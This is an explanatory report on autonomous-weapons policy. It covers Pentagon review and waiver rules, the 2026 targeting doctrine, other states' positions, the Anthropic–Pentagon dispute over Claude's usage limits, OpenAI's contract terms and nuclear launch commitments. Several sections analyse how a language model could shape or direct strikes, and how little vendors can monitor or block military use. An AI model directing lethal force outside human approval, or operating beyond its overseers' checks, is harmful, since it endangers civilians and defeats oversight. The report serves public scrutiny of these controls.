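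In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask for a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense, who can then set aside both reviews and the checks that go with them. The text does not define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require an announcement. But a waiver applies only to the senior review, so designers must still leave room for human judgment, and the service that buys the weapon must still have lawyers review it.

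The lawyers' review is a weapons review, a state's check that it can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states bound by the treaty to conduct these reviews. The United States is not bound by it, but its own policy requires them.

The two reviews and the waiver let officials approve a kind of weapon for a kind of use, not an attack on a particular target, and the approval may come years before anyone fires the weapon. Commanders then use it under the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. Those orders may require a person to approve each attack, but the directive does not.

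### What the Pentagon discloses about its reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo" senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps no weapon that needed approval had reached formal development, or the services had found every candidate exempt. Some weapons may also have received waivers, since a weapon with a waiver is not required to undergo the review.

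After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon became less forthcoming. DefenseScoop asked several times whether any autonomous weapon had gone through the process, and a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the process for any particular system. In August 2023, a senior official who worked on AI and autonomy said that the Pentagon had started the process, but that the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that officials had begun to examine at least one weapon, though it could mean only that the working group had begun to meet.

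The Pentagon was then planning to field thousands of cheap drones under a programme called Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised directive, said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, but she did not rule out that some would be. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as disclosing little about the reviews.

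The public therefore does not know how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon has reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted by waiver since March 2019. Congress has its own reporting requirements, but lawmakers can receive information that the public does not. The secrecy does not show that the United States has approved an offensive autonomous weapon, and the 2019 statement is too old to rule out a later approval.

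Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A weapon's file would show which targets it can recognise and which countermeasures its designers fear, and an enemy could use both. The case for withholding the number of reviews and waivers is much weaker. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that there had been no reviews, and there is no obvious reason why publishing a higher number would endanger anyone. The officials who declined to comment in 2023 did not explain why.

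The senior officials who review a weapon that uses AI must verify that it is consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for making military AI reliable and keeping it under control. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete as of April. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

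GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. GAO's review director said that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Some of the ten were also surveillance or planning tools. The survey therefore does not show that the Pentagon fielded an autonomous weapon without the required checks, but an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a weapon could not satisfy the second review.

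### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The updated version must ensure that the military adopts AI systems deliberately and that these systems respect the chain of command.

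The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment standard or the senior reviews, but it does not protect them either. Its general policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to ensure through rigorous testing that AI is reliable and controllable. Officials could cite the first requirement to shorten the reviews or the second to keep them.

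The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". A weapon would meet this definition if a person watched it and could stop it, even if that person approved none of its attacks. It is less clear whether a drone with no radio link would meet it, because the definition does not specify whether correction must be possible before a strike. The drone's crew can't correct it in flight, but they could study what it hit and change the software of the next one.

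The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised its clients that the update could radically change how the United States approaches AI-enabled warfare, but its advice did not describe what the Pentagon had drafted.

As of 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no known press report that the Pentagon had issued the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers a 30 November memo that set deadlines for the planned command, but does not mention a new directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version known to the public. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no update exists, because the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it. The department's online list of directives would be the natural place to check, but it might not include a version that the Pentagon had not cleared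 for release.

The White House memorandum also provided for a classified annex by the same date, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". The annex belongs to the memorandum, not to the directive, and the memorandum's public version does not specify whether the annex covers weapons. If it does, even a complete updated directive would not show outsiders all the rules that apply.

On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, so that an allied country would stop hosting US forces. The letter, Gallego (2026), requests answers by 26 June to six numbered questions:

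1. How will the update prevent friendly fire by these weapons or by software that recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to cost the United States its bases and access abroad?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation by adversaries?
4. Which safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons fielded in their territory or passing through it, and how often?
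6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's unit for this kind of warfare, have any of its own?

No reply from Hegseth has become public, though he could have replied privately. An answer to the fifth question might have provided the most new information, because a list of briefings would show whether the United States has autonomous weapons abroad. Gallego also asked about targeting software, which the 2023 directive does not cover, so an answer about the directive alone would have been incomplete. He did not ask how many weapons the Pentagon had reviewed, approved or exempted by waiver.

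The Pentagon has sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Its press release, printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes a memorandum under which lawyers should generally finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same weapon and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who denies a request must explain why in writing, and a request that gets no decision within 30 days goes to Hegseth's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version of what seems to be the same memorandum in November.

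This probably affects more weapons than the senior reviews do. Many counter-drone guns are exempt from senior review because they are supervised, defensive and fire only at equipment, so the ordinary legal and safety reviews are the main check on them. Reusing test results makes sense when two bases want the same gun for the same purpose. But the release describes a duty to justify refusals and mentions no such duty for approvals, which gives a cautious official a reason to approve.

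### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The military approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News read the document and described it in a June article carried by NDTV. The text is unclassified, but the newest public version dates from 2018, so the public cannot read the 2024 or 2026 revisions.

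According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon, however, told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

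The two statements agree about current practice and do not strictly contradict each other, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the Pentagon's reply describes the present. But a reader could easily take "always" as a promise, even though the military's planners expect that the practice may have to change.

Bloomberg's quotations do not show what the doctrine means by an "action". It could mean sending a drone to look at a road, adding a building to a list of proposed targets, or firing. If AI only starts a search, a person still selects the target. If AI starts an attack while a person monitors it, the weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive, and any use outside the exemptions would need senior approval or a waiver. A "completely autonomous" system goes further, since the phrase does not mention anyone monitoring it.

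The Pentagon's reply does not define "critical operational decisions" or explain what would make selection autonomous. If an officer approves a computer's proposal after a few seconds, the Pentagon can say that its AI did not select the target autonomously. The reply covers only AI. A Phalanx gun selects missiles and fires at them by itself, so the reply is accurate only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's computer as AI. On that reading, a gun that follows fixed rules may fire without a person approving each target, but a gun that uses a learned image classifier does not.

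The directive governs whether a new weapon is authorised, and it would allow the supervised systems predicted in the doctrine if senior officials approved them. The press statement does not limit what commanders may do, and the doctrine's prediction does not authorise a new weapon.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. It tells staff to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Some Centcom personnel reportedly relied on it in this way before the strike on the school in Minab. The Joint Staff said the revision resulted from a process lasting several years, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from the Iran war. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools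 they use.

All of this comes from one news organisation's reading of a document that others cannot check. The surrounding paragraphs might show that "actions" has a narrow meaning, or that the authors considered full autonomy only for a particular task such as missile defence. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing the text, as it has with earlier versions, sometimes after requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

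### The UK, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Other governments have stated their positions in policy papers, at the Geneva talks and to the press. Many of these statements are about which treaty a government would accept, which may differ from what it allows its own army to do. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries at the November 2026 conference in Geneva wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Every member must agree, so a few governments can block a treaty.

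| Country | What it has stated | What it leaves undefined | What is unpublished or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Weapons that select and attack targets need "context-appropriate" human involvement | How much involvement suits which context | Whether ministers will stop requiring a person to choose every target |
| China | It would ban a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons and regulate the rest | How much human control makes a weapon acceptable | How its army applies this to its own weapons |
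| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should decide how to keep human control | What the minimum of human control is | The rules for drones such as the V2U |
| Israel | Existing law is enough, and analysts must examine each target that its software proposes | What an examination must include | The orders for using Lavender and the Gospel, and how often analysts reject proposals |
| Ukraine | Officials say the rules prohibit AI in the final stage of an attack on people | Whether this includes steering toward a person whom the pilot has marked | The exact wording of the rule and any exceptions |

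The British phrase comes from a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper. Much like the American "appropriate levels", it rules out weapons with too little human involvement but does not specify how much is enough. The ministry has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop a requirement that people should always choose targets. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That requirement is stricter than the published phrase, which would allow a commander to choose a kind of target and an area. Either British forces follow an internal rule that goes beyond the policy paper, or the press summarised the policy loosely. The government could relax an internal rule without changing its published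 policy.

In 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. This ban would be narrower than it sounds. A Chinese paper from that year lists five basic characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they work without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of circumstances or targets, and they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. A drone that attacks only trucks, or that its crew can recall, would fall outside the ban. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting weapons with these characteristics and regulating other autonomous weapons, which could remain legal if people kept control of them.

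In Geneva, Russia has proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covers uncrewed systems working without any operator but excludes munitions. If a drone that destroys itself in its attack counts as a munition, the definition would exclude the V2U, even the versions without a radio. Russia could then support limits on autonomous weapons under its own definition and keep using these drones.

Israel's statement that analysts examine each target is firmer than anything in the American directive, which has no rule for software that only proposes targets. But Israel made the statement in reply to press allegations, not in a published order, and the officers who described 20-second reviews dispute it. Mother Jones writes that Israel's military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. With that many targets, an unpublished standard for what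 counts as an examination could affect a great many people.

Ukraine's reported rule is the only one of the five that singles out attacks on people. If officials mean it literally, a pilot who marks a soldier may not let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, although both armies use such guidance. If they mean only that software may not choose the soldier, this guidance is allowed. The rule as described does not protect people inside vehicles, so a drone could search for a truck by itself and kill its driver. The reported "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar would have broken the rule on either reading, if the rule existed at the time.

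Of the published positions, only Britain's might forbid a drone that flies to an area without a radio link, searches for military trucks and attacks the first one it recognises. That depends on what "context-appropriate" means and whether the reported requirement survives. The United States could use the drone after two senior reviews or a waiver. China's proposed ban would cover it only if it also learned by itself and attacked regardless of its target. Russia's definition might exclude it as a munition, Israel would apply the existing law of war, and Ukraine's reported rule would not obviously prevent it.

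The law of war still applies in all these countries, and it could make a particular attack illegal, for example if civilians were driving similar trucks nearby. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the UK, China, Russia and Ukraine to conduct weapons reviews. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol. Article 36 does not require states to publish their lawyers' conclusions, so a government can comply without disclosing which autonomous weapons it has reviewed or what limits the lawyers set.

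## Has a general-purpose AI model been given control of weapons?

The best-documented military uses of general-purpose AI do not include weapons release. They involve large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. The US military has used Claude to help analyse intelligence, and it is testing software that turns a commander's spoken words into orders for drones. Neither case involves an announced system in which a language model selects targets or fires without a person's approval. Someone may still have announced such a system, since a claim in a foreign procurement notice or a start-up's brochure could attract little attention.

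Much of the strongest evidence comes from a lawsuit. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on Claude, one of them on autonomous weapons. The case made public how the military obtains such a model and how little its maker can see once the military has it.

### How a language model could influence an attack

A language model can affect whom an army attacks even if it isn't connected to a weapon. If it condenses several hundred pages of intelligence into one and leaves out a report that a warehouse is now a clinic, an officer who reads only the summary may approve a strike on the building without knowing this. The US military has used Claude with Maven to summarise intelligence. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay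 Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

A model that ranks targets comes closer to controlling weapons release. Officers who are short of time may start at the top of the list and never reach the bottom, so the ranking can determine which targets they attack. Press reports conflict on whether Claude ranked targets in the Iran campaign.

A model can also direct other programs, and engineers then call it an agent. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude as able to carry out tasks without continuing direction from a user when it has access to tools. Such an agent could send a drone to photograph a road, pass the pictures to image-recognition software and request a strike on what it found. Whether the strike then needed a person's approval would depend on the design of the last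 program in the chain.

The order describes this as something Claude can do, not as something the military has done with weapons. The closest evidence in it is that, by January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, in which an agent might attack a computer network. Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review, because it excludes cyber weapons. The public evidence on agents that direct physical weapons consists mostly of proposals, such as the "agentic warfare" that Scale AI promotes.

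Turning a commander's words into orders for drones is further along, because the Pentagon is paying companies to build software that does it.

### The contest for voice-commanded drone swarms

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, opened a $100 million contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes the goal as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the autonomous warfare group, told vendors he wanted troops to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they had in mind, according to Defense One (2026).

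The $100 million is the maximum total for several awards. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* explains that vendors compete in rounds of growing difficulty and drop out if they fail to complete one, and that the best can move straight to contracts for large-scale fielding. Evaluators run live tests and check whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with different makers' vehicles. The contest was due to last six months, but in November, ten months after it opened, the Pentagon was still promising to publish the results once the contest ended.

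Breaking Defense (2026) notes that an orchestrator must understand speech amid the noise of a battle and then work out what the words require of the machines. Both tasks are difficult. Suppose a commander says, "Leave the trucks east of the river until the scouts are clear, then hit them." The software has to extract a type of target, an area and a condition, and divide the work among the drones. If it drops the condition, the drones may attack while the scouts are still there. A model that only translates orders can therefore change the outcome of an attack, even without authority over targets. An operator who had to confirm a written version of the order could catch such a mistake.

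OpenAI's part in the contest is an example of the narrow roles companies claim for their models. Two defence contractors included its technology in successful bids. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) said the technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. But a graphic in one bid placed OpenAI's software inside the "Orchestrator", between the operator and the machines, and described its function as "command-and-control". Both descriptions may refer to the same translation step, but "command-and-control" could also mean a larger role.

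Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI also entered the contest, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Musk had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic reportedly made a pitch too, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, which suggests that the company did not object to drones as such.

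It is still unclear how much control the winning software will leave to a person. The Los Angeles Times describes the aim as swarms that can make decisions and carry out missions without human intervention. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes a Navy official as saying that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". That could describe an operator who approves every strike or one who gives a single order to a hundred drones and watches.

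### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the two fell out. According to the California court's order, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. When the Pentagon did so, Anthropic's policy for military users already prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

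In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to lethal autonomous warfare and to surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also wrote that AI makes surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection about reliability could disappear as models improve. Transformer quotes Amodei as writing that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense",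 and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military may use AI. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In a speech that month, quoted in Hendrix's *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), he rejected models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

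This worry is reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The judge saw the call as part of an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. But if an exception depends on a phone call, the company still decides whether to grant it.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of military work, or invoke a law that would treat it as essential to national security and could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

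Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

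thezvi, in *AI #158*, a newsletter on AI, argued that week that both sides wanted the same thing on autonomous weapons: to keep Directive 3000.09 and wait until the technology was ready. If so, the practical difference was small at the time. It could grow, because the government can rewrite the directive, as Trump ordered in June, while a contract limit stays in place until both parties change it.

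### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. The cases had different outcomes, mostly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

The law at issue in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and lacked a sound basis for the designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

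The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April, heard arguments on 19 May and ruled for the government on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under the Act, a supply chain risk can come from "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.

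ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions and said they did not dispute the California court's conclusions.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, on updates it could in theory supply, and on past refusals of government requests. One refusal described in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

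The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic's FASCSA designation stays in force despite the California judgment, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

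The two cases were about the government's powers over a supplier. Neither required the judges to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### What OpenAI's terms would forbid

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its limits looked similar to Anthropic's, but Transformer argues that they are weak. The table compares the OpenAI wording that Transformer quotes with Anthropic's position in the court record.

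| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems"; a human in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | OpenAI's longer wording depends on what other rules require |
| Human decisions | No general rule beyond its two limits | No "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" | OpenAI's clause applies only where a person's approval is already required |
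| Where the model runs | On systems run by the Pentagon or its contractors | "Cloud-only", not on devices such as drones | OpenAI excludes a model on board a weapon |
| Enforcement | By contract alone | Classifiers, programs that check how people use the model | OpenAI may be able to detect or block some uses |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Concessions from the Pentagon, according to thezvi | Depends on wording that thezvi only summarises |

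Suppose a model in a data centre directs a swarm of drones that hunts trucks, and senior officials have approved the swarm but nobody approves each strike. Anthropic's limit would forbid using Claude this way. OpenAI's short statement, that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, would forbid using OpenAI's models this way. But OpenAI's longer wording applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the senior officials' approval had satisfied every rule. If the Pentagon later loosened the directive, OpenAI's limit would loosen too, unless the agreement refers to the rules in force when the parties signed it.

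If a model ranks 40 vehicles and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms clearly forbid this, because the officer formally selects the targets. The officer's approval also satisfies OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's limits were already in force when the military began using Claude with Maven.

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's about a model on board a drone. OpenAI's cloud-only rule would exclude it even if a pilot approved every strike, while Anthropic's limit would apply only if no one approved the strikes. OpenAI reasons that an autonomous weapon in battle needs the model on board because an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre. Anthropic rejects this, according to reporting in *The Atlantic* quoted by Transformer, because networks can link drones to data centres and the military will want to keep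 the drones connected to the most powerful models.

Anthropic's argument is stronger. A model in a data centre could pick an area, rank the vehicles in it and send the list to a drone. The drone would need only a small image-recognition program to finish the attack, and could do so even if it then lost its connection to the model.

The cloud rule may not apply to the swarm contest either. OpenAI's partners included its open-source model in their bids, and a contractor can run an open-source model on its own computers, where OpenAI's classifiers would not monitor it. OpenAI said it would make sure any use of its tools followed its usage policies if a partner won, but it did not explain how it would check.

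Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the company's principles. This is a weaker condition than requiring human approval, because a commander who activates a drone swarm is responsible for what it does even if nobody looks at a target before it strikes.

### Google and xAI

Less is known about what Google and xAI have accepted. Hegseth's January order covers all Pentagon contracts for AI services, so new agreements with either company should allow any lawful use. Under such a term, the supplier has no separate ground for objecting to an autonomous weapon that the law and Pentagon policy permit.

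xAI reached an agreement to put its model on classified networks at nearly the same time as OpenAI, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job*. Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons from 2018 until the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. Dropping the pledge made such work possible under Google's own rules, but the principles are not a contract and don't show what Google has agreed to supply. Some employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, though they did so in a personal capacity.

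### Claude and the operation against Maduro

US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in January 2026, and press reports soon linked Claude to the operation. The UnPopulist, a commentary magazine, calls Claude "an integral part of the DOD's efforts from Venezuela to Iran". This claim that the military used Claude does not specify whether the model summarised intercepted calls, helped plan a route or did something closer to targeting.

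According to the court record, Michael accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The judge could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

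This may have been the Maduro operation, but the judge's account does not name the operation. Even if it was, the exchange shows only that the military used Claude in some way and that someone at Anthropic asked about it. Showing that Claude helped choose a target would require the Pentagon or its contractor to disclose what staff asked the model and what they did with the answers.

### What a vendor can see on a classified network

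Anthropic probably could not answer this question from its own records. According to evidence in the California case, which the government did not rebut, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It also can't read military users' prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. The Pentagon and cloud providers, not Anthropic, test each new model before the military uses it.

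The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore a promise by the customer. The judge described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. A model's training may still lead it to refuse a request wherever it runs, and this behaviour troubled the appeals court. But whether it refuses depends on the information in the request. A request to rank 40 vehicles by military value looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will send it straight to armed drones.

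OpenAI may see more, because it plans to run and update classifiers alongside its models. Sources disagree about how much those classifiers could stop. thezvi understood the contract to let OpenAI design its own safeguards and refuse requests. A source familiar with the negotiations, cited by *The Verge* and repeated in Transformer, said that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI could not use them to block anything the government considered legal. The first objection holds whatever the contract says, because a classifier can check the text that passes through the model but not what the officer reading it does.

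A vendor's published limit is good evidence of what the customer agreed to, but poor evidence of how the military uses the model. Anthropic's limit was firm enough for the Pentagon to end the relationship over it. Yet if staff broke that limit on a classified network, Anthropic would probably find out only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a leaker told it. The absence of a limit is equally poor evidence of use, since a contract for all lawful uses may cover a model that only summarises reports.

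## What have nuclear-armed states said about AI and the decision to launch?

No nuclear-armed state has announced that a machine may decide to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine have publicly endorsed human control in some form, while Israel and North Korea have not. None of these commitments is a treaty, though the United States has put a weaker version into law. Most of the commitments concern a leader's order to attack, and few mention the warning and advice that the leader would act on, although armed forces already rely on computers for both.

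### From warning to launch

Planners do much of the target selection for nuclear forces years ahead, when they write the options a leader would later choose from. Six steps lead from signs of an enemy attack to a launch in response.

| Step | What happens | Known automation | Promised human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later pick up the missiles | Computers detect and track launches | Only in wording that covers "informing" a decision |
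| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading | Computers predict where missiles will land | As for warning |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the options | The US military plans to use AI to support decisions | As for warning |
| Authorisation | The leader chooses an option and proves their identity | None acknowledged | In some form by all seven states |
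| Transmission | A coded order goes out to the forces | Communications equipment relays it; Russia's Perimeter can send it by rocket | In wording that covers "executing" a decision |
| Launch | Crews check the code and fire | The missile guides itself | As for transmission |

General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions. The US president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, or less if a submarine fires it from nearby. Once officers have assessed the warning and reached the president, he may have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them.

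### The wording of the commitments

Most of the wording in this table comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Public wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France | "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint working paper, 2022 |
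| US | "in all cases", a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National report, May 2026 |
| UK | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| China and US | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' meeting, November 2024 |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | National report, 2026 |
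| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN |
| Israel | None known | It does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | None known | Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an "automatic" strike |

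France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise jointly, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). It covers the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. If a program filtered satellite data and its output was critical to the president's choice, a person would have to be involved in the filtering. But the three governments did not define "critical", so each can decide which steps count. They wrote the paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has no legal force.

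The U.S. Department of Defense made a similar promise in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. As the Arms Control Association quotes it, a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to" informing or carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 keeps the human in the loop but drops the phrase "all actions critical to". The newer wording might be satisfied by one officer between the software and the president, whereas the older wording seems to require a person at every critical step. The administration may not have intended any difference.

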